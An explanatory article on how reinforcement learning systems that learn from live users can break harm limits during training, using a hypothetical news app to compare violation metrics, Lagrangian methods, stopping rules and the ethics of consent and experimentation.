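# Constraint violations during training when reinforcement learning runs on live users

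## Learning from live users and the limits placed on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts so that later actions earn higher numbers. Game-playing programs learn this way by playing against copies of themselves, and robots learn this way in physics simulators. Some recommender systems, dialogue systems and language models learn from live users instead. They show a user an article or a reply, record the response, and update on it. Developers may also set a limit on such a system, for instance on how often it may show harmful material. A system can respect that limit once training ends and still break it many times during training, which exposes live users to the violations.

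### Basic terms and a running example

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose what to show, say or do in each situation. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to increase, based on a signal such as a click, an accepted edit or a thumbs-up. A *cost* is a separate number that measures an unwanted outcome. A *constraint* is a requirement that a cost stay below a limit or, in some versions, that performance stay above a minimum.

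A hypothetical news app chooses one article for each reader who opens it. The reward is 1 if the article satisfies the reader and 0 otherwise. The app's current ranking satisfies half of its readers, so its average reward is 0.5. This ranking is the *baseline policy*, which is the policy already in use and whose performance the team knows. The cost is 1 if the article harms the reader, for example by scaring them off a medicine they need, and 0 otherwise. The team allows harm in at most 5% of sessions, and the current ranking stays within that limit. For now, the example assumes that the app can observe harm whenever it occurs.

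The team could drop the separate cost and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reader is harmed. With a penalty of 2, two more satisfied readers would make up for one harmed reader, and someone would have to justify that trade-off. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning methods, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) similarly object that penalties leave the designer to balance performance against safety by hand. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a smooth penalty may be unable to represent violations that are rare but catastrophic.

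Nobody knows how a new article will affect readers until some of them have seen it. Showing it to find out is called *exploration*, and a system that learns by trial has to do some. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that exploration is more tightly limited with people than in a game, because a bad trial can harm the person, burden them or drive them away from the system.

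The usual measure of what learning costs is *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with always acting by the best policy. Over $T$ sessions it is

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{L}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward in session $t$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\mathcal{L}$ is the learning algorithm. Theorists typically prove that this quantity grows slowly over a long run. That is less comfort than it sounds to the first users. Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with such a guarantee may still perform very poorly early on, when it has little data. They also note that nobody can observe the true regret of a live system, since the calculation requires the value of the best policy, which is the thing the system is trying to find.

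### The constrained problem

The standard model of a task with both a reward and a limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) credits to work by Altman in 1999. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ (what it can tell about the reader and the moment) and takes an action $a_t$ (an article). It receives a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

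$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $d$ is the limit, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average cost at or below $d$.

Tomilin and colleagues require the limit to hold from every starting state, which for the news app would mean 5% for every type of reader. The general model in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), limits only the average over starting states, which is looser. Under that version, the app could harm a tenth of its readers in 32% of their sessions and still meet the limit, if the rate for everyone else was 2%. The news app uses this looser kind of limit, averaged over all sessions.

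The app also fits a simpler model, the *contextual bandit*, which is the same problem with a single step. A reader arrives, the app picks an article, the reward and cost come in, and the episode is over. If $x$ stands for what the app knows about the reader, the task becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,a)]\le 0.05 .$$

The simplification assumes that today's article doesn't affect who visits tomorrow or what mood they are in. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this a modelling choice and not a fact about the world. If an app's stories slowly change its readers' tastes, or drive away readers they have harmed, the app needs a model that accounts for these effects over time.

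Now suppose that the app adds two kinds of article whose effects nobody has measured. Alarming health stories would satisfy 65% of readers and harm 13%. Local reporting would satisfy 55% and harm 3%. The best policy within the limit turns out to be a mixture, with health stories in one session out of five and local reporting in the rest: it satisfies 57% of readers and harms exactly 5%. (That the answer is a mixture is no quirk of these numbers. As Rawat explains, a problem with one constraint may need a blend of two fixed policies to reach its optimum.)

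Showing the health stories in every session earns 0.65 on average, more than the 0.57 of the best permitted policy. Regret measured against that policy therefore falls for as long as the app breaks its limit, and a team that watched only regret would mistake the violation for an improvement.

### Simulators, logs and live users

A system can learn in a simulator, on logged data or on live users. In a simulator, a program stands in for the world, so the system can crash a virtual robot many times without hurting anyone. Most reinforcement learning research is done in simulators, according to Rawat. But someone has to build the simulator, and people are hard to simulate. Rawat describes a pricing project on a Chinese shopping site that skipped simulation because no accurate simulator of its market existed.

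Learning on logged data means training on a record of past choices and outcomes, such as last year's sessions on the news app. This exposes no reader to anything new, but the log contains only what an earlier policy showed. If the old ranking never included a health story, last year's sessions contain no evidence about how many readers health stories harm, and more computation can't provide it.

*Live-user learning* is training in which the policy being learned acts on real users and is updated from their responses. Rawat calls the wider class "in-field" learning, a term coined because the standard vocabulary has no word that distinguishes it from learning in a simulator. Live-user learning gives the system evidence about the people it serves, including how they react to articles that no log contains. It is also the only one of these settings in which a half-trained policy reaches a user.

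Projects move between the settings. According to Rawat, even a bandit algorithm that will eventually learn in the field typically goes through simulation and historical logs first, because exploration on real customers costs money. A system can also serve people without learning from them. If the team trains a policy on logs and freezes it before release, users meet one fixed policy whose cost the team could try to estimate beforehand. If the team then retrains every night on the day's sessions and releases the result every morning, the app is learning from live users again, but in slow rounds.

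### Three meanings of "online"

Papers often call this kind of learning "online", a term that causes much confusion because it has at least three meanings, only one of which involves users.

"Online" can mean that a system updates after every interaction. For language models, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes a sequential setting, in which the model updates after every comparison of two replies, from a batch setting, in which it updates only after a large number of comparisons because updating a large model takes a lot of computation. This meaning concerns only the timing of updates, so it excludes the news app that retrains overnight, although the app's readers meet a new and partly trained policy every morning.

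Training is also called online when the system learns from outputs that its current version has just produced, rather than from a stock of older ones. This is the usual sense in "online RLHF". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tunes a language model towards replies that people prefer. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines how online the training is by $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that writes the replies. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline if the copy is never refreshed. The prompts came from a public collection of old ChatGPT conversations and a set of mathematics problems. A trained scoring model rated the conversational replies, and a checking program marked the mathematics. No user received any of the replies, even when the training was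 fully online.

Training on fresh outputs still helped a lot. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of helpfulness, the same training method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 83.1% online and 53.2% offline. Engineers can therefore get much of what they want from "online" training without exposing anyone to the model while it learns.

The literature does not always separate this meaning from the next. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, describe online learning roughly as deploying the intermediate models and asking people about their responses. In their own experiments, a trained preference model judges the responses because they could not afford human feedback. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports on projects that came closer to this description, sending new models to crowdworkers about once a week. The crowdworkers did interact with partly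 trained models, but they were hired to rate them, unlike people who come to a chatbot for help.

In the remaining meaning, which is the one at issue here, the system acts on real users and learns from what follows. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "online learning" this way, for a model that keeps improving from its own deployment, in contrast to training on annotations and simulated environments. But its experiments ran on two text-based puzzle games. A reader who wants to know whether a method ever put a user at risk therefore can't rely on the term and has to check who received the policy's outputs during training.

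### Within the limit at the end, over it on the way

A *training-time violation* occurs when a policy used during learning breaches the constraint. *Satisfaction at convergence* means that the final policy meets the constraint, whether or not earlier policies did. Zhao and colleagues use this distinction to classify the methods in their survey. Learning produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n$. Methods that are safe after convergence guarantee only that $\pi_n$ meets the constraint, while methods that are safe during training must keep every policy in the sequence within it and generally have to explore more cautiously as a result.

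The news app's team does not know the harm rates of the new articles, so it cannot set the penalty for harm in advance. Instead, it uses a common type of method that finds the penalty by trial and error. The app scores each kind of article by its average reward minus a weight times its average harm, and it shows the kind with the higher score in all but a few trial sessions. The weight starts at zero and rises by 0.3 after every week in which harm occurred in more than 5% of sessions.

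| Week | Penalty weight | Score, health stories | Score, local reporting | Shown | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.550 | Health | 13% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.541 | Health | 13% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.572 | 0.532 | Health | 13% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.523 | Health | 13% |
| 5 onwards | 1.2 | 0.494 | 0.514 | Local | 3% |

From the fifth week the app satisfies 55% of its readers, better than the old ranking, and harms 3%, well within the limit. An auditor who tested only the finished policy would pass it. In each of the first four weeks, however, about 13,000 of the 100,000 sessions harmed the reader, when the limit allowed 5,000.

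Nothing malfunctioned in those four weeks. The weight rises only after harm exceeds the limit, so under this method the app learns to stop only after a breach. Rawat runs a gentler version on a simulated factory with a carbon budget, where the weight can also fall. The weight climbs from zero to about 1.4, and the final policy emits 28.4 units against a budget of 31.4. Under the rule that sets the weight, it could have risen above zero only after an estimate put emissions over the budget.

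Testing only the final policy misses such a spell. In the main results of *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when the final version's average cost per episode stays below a threshold, and they report violations during training separately, in an appendix. An experiment on tutoring systems, also without live users, shows the same pattern as the news app. *MC-CPO* (2026) compares a constrained learner with an unconstrained one and with one that filters out bad actions only at evaluation. The constrained learner's violation rate falls to near zero after an initial spell of breaches. During training, the filtered learner behaves exactly like the unconstrained one, which breaks the constraint in nearly every episode, so a filter added at release would not have protected students who used the system before then.

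How much of this is avoidable depends on what the team knows at the outset. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) notes that a system that learns about danger only by failing must fail a few times. The news app is in a slightly better position, because its limit tolerates some harm. Had the team known from the start that local reporting harms only 3% of readers, it could have tried the health stories in one session out of ten. Overall harm would then have been 4%, and the app would have learned the same facts inside its limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove a related general result, that a system given a strictly safe policy can learn without any violations, with probability as close to certainty as one likes.

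Testing the finished policy of a system that learns from its users does not show how much harm people bore, or might bear, while it was learning. Assessing that harm requires a way to count the constraint violations and a judgement about which ones matter. It also requires some idea of what a method can guarantee about the policies used during training, and of whether users' responses would reveal a violation at all.

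## When a violation during learning is a real harm

In its four weeks over the limit, the news app harmed readers in about 52,000 sessions, when the limit allowed 20,000. The case for objecting to such a breach, however good the finished policy turns out to be, rests on four premises:

1. The system carries out its exploratory action on a person.
2. Breaking the limit goes together with harm to that person.
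3. Later gains to other people do not undo the harm.
4. A safer action was available.

If all four premises are true, someone suffered a harm that the developers could have avoided and that nothing later repaired. A guarantee about the final policy is not enough, because it does not cover that person. The argument also assumes that avoidable, unrepaired harm counts against a system, which few people would deny. The four premises are easier to dispute, since each is false or doubtful in some ordinary cases.

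### An action carried out on a person

Companies experimented on their users long before their products learned by themselves. In an *A/B test*, engineers choose two versions of something, show each to a random share of users and compare the results. In *Exploring or Exploiting*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discussed a newer practice, in which an autonomous system runs the experiments. They argued that its particular risks had received too little attention, although such techniques were already being tested at a massive scale, and that the matter was urgent because they were being used in transport and healthcare. Engineers can consider whether version B might hurt anybody before they run an A/B test, but in live-user learning the algorithm picks the trials, perhaps thousands a day, and each may reach a user without a person having reviewed it.

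*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the risks of exploration as comparable to those of releasing an untested system. It cites two fatal crashes, one in which an Uber vehicle on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in May 2016. These are cases of immature software on public roads more than of exploration in the technical sense, because neither car tried a manoeuvre to find out what would happen. The Tempe case does show that the person who bears the risk need not be a user, since the woman was a pedestrian whom no terms of service could have covered.

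### Whether the breach tracks harm

Suppose that a coding assistant learns from programmers as they work, and that its developers want programmers to reject no more than 20% of its suggestions. In a week of exploration they reject 30%. On 100,000 suggestions, that makes 10,000 rejections too many. If each one takes a second, the whole breach costs all the programmers together less than three hours. The assistant has acted on people and broken its limit, but the harm is close to nothing, because a programmer reads each suggestion before it takes effect. (An accepted suggestion that opens a security hole is another matter, and this limit wouldn't count it at all.)

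Someone in a crisis who asks a chatbot what to do is at much greater risk from a bad reply. They may act on it at once, with nobody to check it, and may be unable to reverse what follows. A single bad reply can do serious harm, but if the cost is either 0 or 1, it gets the same 1 as the programmer's rejected line. Unless the cost also reflects severity, the total is a poor guide to how bad the violations were.

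A limit can also rest on a poor proxy. If the news app could not observe harm, its team might limit the share of articles that contain alarming medical words. A policy that tried showing more reports about a recalled drug would break this limit but might protect readers, while a cheerful article about a fake cure would pass. Breaking the limit is therefore evidence of harm, and staying within it evidence of safety, only to the extent that the proxy correlates with harm.

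Even with a perfect measure of harm, a limit on an average describes all sessions together. A reader harmed in a week when the rate was 3% has suffered as much as one harmed in a week when it was 13%. A breach means that more readers were harmed than the team had agreed to accept. A small breach may therefore matter little. A week at 5.1% harms only 200 more readers per 100,000 sessions than a week at 4.9%, although only the first breaks the limit.

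### Who pays for exploration and who gains

When an algorithm passes over the option that currently looks best in order to learn about another, the current user gets the option that looks worse, and later users benefit from what the algorithm learns. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as what economists call an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another. Here, they treat future users as imposing it on the present user.

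The users harmed during learning are sometimes the same people who benefit later. A daily reader of the news app who gets a few dull articles in January may get better ones for the rest of the year, and has little to complain about. The argument that later gains don't make up for early harm is much stronger for a one-time visitor, or for a reader who leaves because of a bad article, since neither receives those gains.

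Raghavan and colleagues also show that the burden can fall on one group because another is present. They study LinUCB, a standard algorithm for personalising content, which picks the option that could plausibly have the best result given the data so far. They measure the regret that falls on a minority of users, first with the minority alone on the system and then with a majority beside it. In an example loosely based on driving directions for different populations, the minority's regret stays below a constant when the algorithm serves only them. With the majority present, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of users, so 100 times as many users means about ten times as much regret for the minority.

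The extra data from the majority made things worse for the minority, which is surprising because in this model one policy is best for everyone. The damage comes entirely from the way the system learns. In a slight variation of the example, the majority's presence instead saves the minority from a large loss. The paper proves that no algorithm can always do as well for the minority, even approximately, as the better of learning with the majority present and learning without it.

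They also found that if users and options vary enough, a *greedy* algorithm, which always takes the option that looks best so far, learns nearly as well as any other. The natural variety of the data provides the exploration, and the harm from one group to another nearly vanishes. The proof relies on small random variation in every feature the algorithm sees, and a team would have to check whether its own users' data has that variation. These results are theorems about lost reward in a mathematical model. They don't show that any real minority has borne more harm from exploration, but they do show that a good average result across all users is no evidence that none has.

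A utilitarian may reply that later gains can outweigh a harm without undoing it. Harming 50 readers now looks worthwhile if it spares 5,000 later. This reply weakens the complaint, but the conclusion still holds, because weighing the harm done during learning requires knowing how large it was.

### The cost of not learning

When people say a safer action was available, they usually mean the baseline policy, which may be harmful too. Imagine a variant of the news app whose current ranking harms readers in 8% of sessions. As before, the new health stories cause harm in 13% of sessions and the new local reporting in 3%. The team doesn't know these rates and tries each kind in 500 sessions. The health stories harm about 65 readers and local reporting about 15, for a total of 80, which is about how many the old ranking would have harmed in the same 1,000 sessions. Switching to local reporting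 then spares about 5,000 readers in every 100,000 sessions, whom the team would have continued to harm if it had refused to explore out of concern for its users.

This is the most serious objection to the four-premise argument. Meyer and Chabris (2015) made a general version of it, arguing that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing A on everyone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The education company Pearson gave students at different schools three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Critics condemned the experiment, yet the students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems. Encouraging everyone on instinct might therefore have made the product worse, and probably no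 one would have complained. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025) reports a similar pattern in government, where Norwegian agencies found it easier to roll out programmes of uncertain effect on a large scale than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them.

The objection is right that a team has to count the harm its present policy does and compare the trial with that, however familiar the policy is. But this justifies much less of the trial's harm than it may seem to. Of the 52,000 harmful sessions in the original example, about 39,000 came in the second, third and fourth weeks. The need to learn can't justify those sessions, because the app already had a full week of data on the health stories, and more data would have added little to the estimate of how often they did harm. The app kept showing the stories because its penalty was still too low.

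A team can also choose how much to explore. The team in the variant learned what it needed from 1,000 sessions, but it could have tried a few dozen first. The downside of not learning is a reason to run some trial, but it doesn't determine how many people should be in it or how soon it should stop.

### Whether people object to the experiment or to what is in it

Meyer and colleagues tested whether people judge experiments more harshly than the policies being compared. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they described a decision and asked participants to rate it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to remember a safety checklist. Some participants read that he prints it on every doctor's badge, others that he hangs a poster of it in every room, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other. The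 badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Lack of consent was part of the reason. In the four experiments where the researchers sorted participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made that complaint, although neither group's descriptions mentioned consent. The researchers consider this inconsistent, since each person in the test receives one of the same two untested policies.

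Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, had a simpler explanation: people may object to an experiment only because they object to one of its policies. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The three authors re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios and estimated how each participant would have rated the worse of the two policies. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the worse policies 3.44, so this comparison showed no aversion to the experiments themselves.

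Each participant had rated only one option, so that estimate paired answers from different people. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, dealt with this by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test still scored below each person's least-liked policy. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the test as the best option, compared with 44% who ranked it as the worst. Researchers still dispute how far the finding extends. Mazar and co-authors reproduced the original result but did not find it consistently in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the alterations changed too many things at once to show why.

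*Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), a more recent reply, compares what people approve of with what they choose. Participants considered a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The options were to promote it with a letter, to promote it with a reminder inside the refrigerator, or to run a randomised test of the two. Only 39% called the test the morally best option, but 61% said they would choose it. When the choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test, as did 67% of a separate group of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. Moral discomfort evidently doesn't stop people from experimenting. But the participants had a chance to earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the data, and they were not subjects in the experiment themselves.

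Little of this research applies directly to a policy that breaks a limit on harm. The researchers mostly chose pairs of policies that people found acceptable, unlike a policy that harms 13% of readers. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that a company can make an objectionable experiment acceptable by leaving out the objectionable policy. On their view, which is the most sceptical about experiment aversion, users would have good reason to protest against the health stories.

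### Consent

A person has a weaker complaint about a violation if they knew the risk and accepted it. People who open a news app have usually agreed only to its terms of service.

The best-known dispute over whether accepting terms of service counts as informed consent concerns Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 people during one week of January 2012. For some users, each friend's post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing of the News Feed. For others, the same applied to posts containing a negative word. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The researchers claimed that all users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when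 they opened their accounts.

Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that a private company had no duty to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but worried that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* (2021) cites Meyer among those who found the experiment acceptable, though it holds that participants were manipulated and harmed. The measured effect was tiny, which counts against serious harm to most people, but an average over some 155,000 people in each condition can't rule out that a few were badly affected.

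Whether missing consent matters seems to depend on the stakes. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) notes that platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and that the risk is usually minimal. For sensitive topics or possibly manipulative strategies, it recommends a setting where researchers can obtain consent or explain the experiment afterwards. Facebook's researchers could have done either, because they knew what they would change and for how long. The developers of a system that explores by itself often can't describe in advance what it will try. They can tell users that it experiments, let them opt out, and block it from certain subjects, but users would still be consenting without knowing the particular risks, because nobody has listed them.

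### Equipoise and stopping rules

In medicine, one condition for trying an uncertain treatment on a patient is *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. *Characteristics of clinical trials associated with appeal and return on investment* (2025), a review of what makes trials attractive to patients, states the usual view that assigning patients at random is ethical only where equipoise can reasonably be said to hold. Under that condition, a doctor who enrols a patient is not knowingly denying the patient a better treatment for the sake of research.

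Equipoise seldom lasts through a trial, because the trial's purpose is to end the uncertainty. Researchers therefore also write *stopping rules* before they begin. The rules set when an independent committee will look at the results so far, and how strong the evidence must be to end the trial early because a treatment is harmful, clearly better, or unlikely to show any benefit. The thresholds have to allow for repeated looks. If each of five looks has the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over the whole trial is about 14%.

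Stopping rules carry over well to a product with many users. The news app could show health stories to 500 readers and withdraw them if 45 or more came to harm. At the true rate of 13%, this rule would withdraw the stories more than 99 times in 100, after about 65 harmful sessions instead of 52,000. If an article harmed exactly 5% of its readers, the rule would wrongly withdraw it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Having many users also helps detect rare harms, which medical trials often miss. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs in one session in 10,000, the app needs about 30,000 sessions, which it gets in a little over two days.

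The same scale exposes more users to risk when harm is slow to appear. If a frightened reader stops a medicine and falls ill a month later, the system will have run more than 400,000 further sessions before the first sign of harm. A stopping rule then also needs a cap on how many people see the new article during the delay, and a way to detect the harm, since clicks will not reveal it.

Equipoise is harder to transfer. In a trial, experts consider two or three treatments at length, while a recommender has thousands of articles to choose from and gets new ones every hour. The recommender's uncertainty is also different from the experts'. LinUCB may choose an option because it has little data on it, even if any doctor could have said that the option was dangerous. Uncertainty about the reward also doesn't imply equipoise about harm, since a team may not know which of two articles will satisfy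 more readers but still have good reason to think that one of them will hurt some.

Equipoise, or uncertainty about which option is better, is easy to establish for the coding assistant because nobody knows which of two harmless suggestions a programmer will prefer, and a wrong guess wastes a second. For the person in crisis, a team may be unsure which of two replies that clinicians accept will help more, and could compare them under close supervision. The team has no such uncertainty about a reply that clinicians already consider dangerous, so it has no justification for letting the system try it.

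## How violations are counted

The same month of harm on the news app could count as a large violation in one paper and as no violation in another, depending on what the authors add up and the period and people they average over.

### Expected harm and actual harm

Most papers place the limit on a policy's *expected cost*, its average over an unlimited number of sessions. The *realised cost* is the harm that actually occurred, which can differ from the expected cost by chance. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 0.05 meets the app's limit, yet it will harm more than 50 readers in nearly half of all weeks with 1,000 sessions. A policy with an expected cost of 0.06 breaks the limit, but in about one such week in ten it will harm 50 or fewer, and the team will see nothing wrong.

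Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, count realised cost by subtracting the limit from the cost of each action and adding up the differences over the whole run. Realised cost is closer to what users experience, while expected cost is a better test of the policy because it leaves out chance. The choice matters little for a large product, because with 100,000 sessions a week, chance moves the weekly harm rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point in most weeks.

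### Per step, per episode or over the whole run

Suppose a session on the app contained ten articles instead of one. A *per-step* limit would require each article to harm no more than 5% of the people who see it. A *per-episode* limit would allow an average of 0.5 harms across the whole session. A policy that shows nine harmless articles and then one that harms half its readers would meet the per-episode limit, although the last article harms ten times as many readers as the per-step limit allows. The per-episode limit makes more sense when harm builds up, since ten mildly alarming articles may together frighten a reader even if none would alone.

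A limit averaged over the whole run is looser still. In the original app, with one article per session, a 5% limit averaged over a year would let the team show health stories for ten weeks in a row and local reporting for the other 42, because the average would be 4.9%.

### On average or with high probability

What a learning algorithm does depends on chance, so two launches of the same app could go differently. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, define violation as an average over all possible runs. Under a 5% limit, an app that harmed 9% of readers in half of the possible runs and 1% in the other half would have zero violation by this definition. But a company launches its app only once, so the share of readers harmed would be either 9% or 1%.

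A bound that holds *with high probability* applies to a single run. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta prove bounds of this kind in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. The team running the algorithm chooses a small number $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds throughout the run. With $\delta=0.01$, about one run in a hundred could break the bound, and the theorem does not limit how badly. Choosing a smaller $\delta$ loosens the bounds only slightly, because they depend on $\delta$ only through a logarithm.

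### Two sums and cancellation

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in use in episode $k$, $C(\pi_k)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. Papers report one of two totals over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{plain sum}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \text{positive-part sum}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;C(\pi_k)-d\}.$$

If there are several constraints, the reported total is for the worst one. In the plain sum, an episode that is safer than required contributes a negative number, which offsets an episode over the limit. This effect is called *cancellation*. The positive-part sum avoids it by counting a safe episode as zero.

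A small version of the news app has 1,000 sessions a week and a limit of 0.05. The policy's expected cost is 0.09 in the first week and 0.01 in the second.

| Week | Expected cost | Expected harms | Harms the limit allows | Added to plain sum | Added to positive-part sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 90 | 50 | +40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 | −40 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

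There is no violation by the plain sum, but there are 40 expected harms above the limit by the positive-part sum. The two sums would also differ for the app that showed health stories for four weeks and then switched to local reporting. Its four bad weeks put it 32,000 harms over the limit. Each later week, at 3%, is 2,000 under it, so after 16 more weeks the plain sum would be back at zero.

Efroni and his co-authors distinguished the plain sum from the positive-part sum and pointed out that a bound on the positive-part sum also bounds the plain sum, but not the other way round. Later papers call the positive-part sum "strong" violation and the plain sum "weak" violation. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) consider the weak version unacceptable for most real applications. Their example is a self-driving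 car, which can't make up for past crashes by driving extra carefully later.

The plain sum measures total harm relative to the limit. Two weeks at exactly 5% would also harm 100 readers, so somebody who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer them to the two weeks in the table. But the safer week in the table comes second. At the end of the first week the app is 40 harms over the limit, and nobody knows whether a safer week will follow. (Conservative bandits also let safe periods offset risky ones, but the safe periods have to come first.) Weeks can offset each other only if the limit is above zero. If the team tolerated no harm, no week could be safer than required, and the two sums would be equal.

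Even the positive-part sum lets days over the limit cancel against days under it when both fall in the same counting period. The app in the table averages 5% over a fortnight, so a fortnightly count shows no violation of either kind. The theory avoids this by treating each episode separately and keeping the policy fixed within it. If a company updates its policy every night but reports a monthly average, days under the limit can again offset days over it.

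"Zero constraint violation" can mean different things, so it helps to check how each result defines it. Zhou and colleagues claim it for their own algorithm, and their table of earlier results also credits it to a linear-programming algorithm by Liu and colleagues. For their own algorithm, the claim is about a plain sum of violations, averaged over runs, so many episodes could still exceed the limit. For the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, it means that no policy used during learning violates the constraint.

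### How Lagrangian methods come to oscillate

The news app's trial-and-error method for setting its penalty belongs to a family called *Lagrangian* methods, and the weight, usually written $\lambda$, is a *Lagrange multiplier*. In the standard version the weight can fall as well as rise:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight moves. With $\eta=4$, a week of health stories, 8 percentage points over the limit, raises the weight by 0.32. A week of local reporting, 2 points under, lowers it by 0.08. Health stories have the higher score while the weight is below 1, and local reporting has it above 1. Starting from zero, the app again shows health stories for four weeks, and then this happens, with 100,000 sessions a week:

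| Week | Weight | Shown | Sessions with harm | Plain sum so far | Positive-part sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | Health | 13% | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 1.28 | Local | 3% | 30,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 | 1.20 | Local | 3% | 28,000 | 32,000 |
| 7 | 1.12 | Local | 3% | 26,000 | 32,000 |
| 8 | 1.04 | Local | 3% | 24,000 | 32,000 |
| 9 | 0.96 | Health | 13% | 32,000 | 40,000 |

The health stories return in week 9 and every fifth week after that, because each safe week lowers the penalty until the reward for breaking the limit outweighs it again. By the end of a year, the plain sum is 26,000, no higher than in week 7, while the positive-part sum has reached 104,000 and keeps growing by 8,000 every five weeks.

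Averaged over a cycle, the app matches the best permitted policy, with health stories one-fifth of the time and harm in 5% of sessions. But it reaches this average by alternating between weeks, although it could have mixed the two kinds of article within each week. It scores articles by a linear trade-off between reward and harm, so each week it shows only the higher-scoring kind unless the two scores are equal.

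The weight also explains why proofs about these methods naturally bound the plain sum. Rearranging the update rule and adding up over all episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

In the app, the weight is a running tally of the plain sum, scaled by $\eta$, so a proof that the weight stays small also shows that the plain sum stays small. Such proofs usually assume that some policy is *strictly* safe, meaning that its cost is below the limit by some margin, called the policy's *slack*. When such a policy exists, a large enough penalty outweighs any reward gained by violating the limit. No similar argument covers the positive-part sum, because later safe weeks can cancel a breach's effect on the weight.

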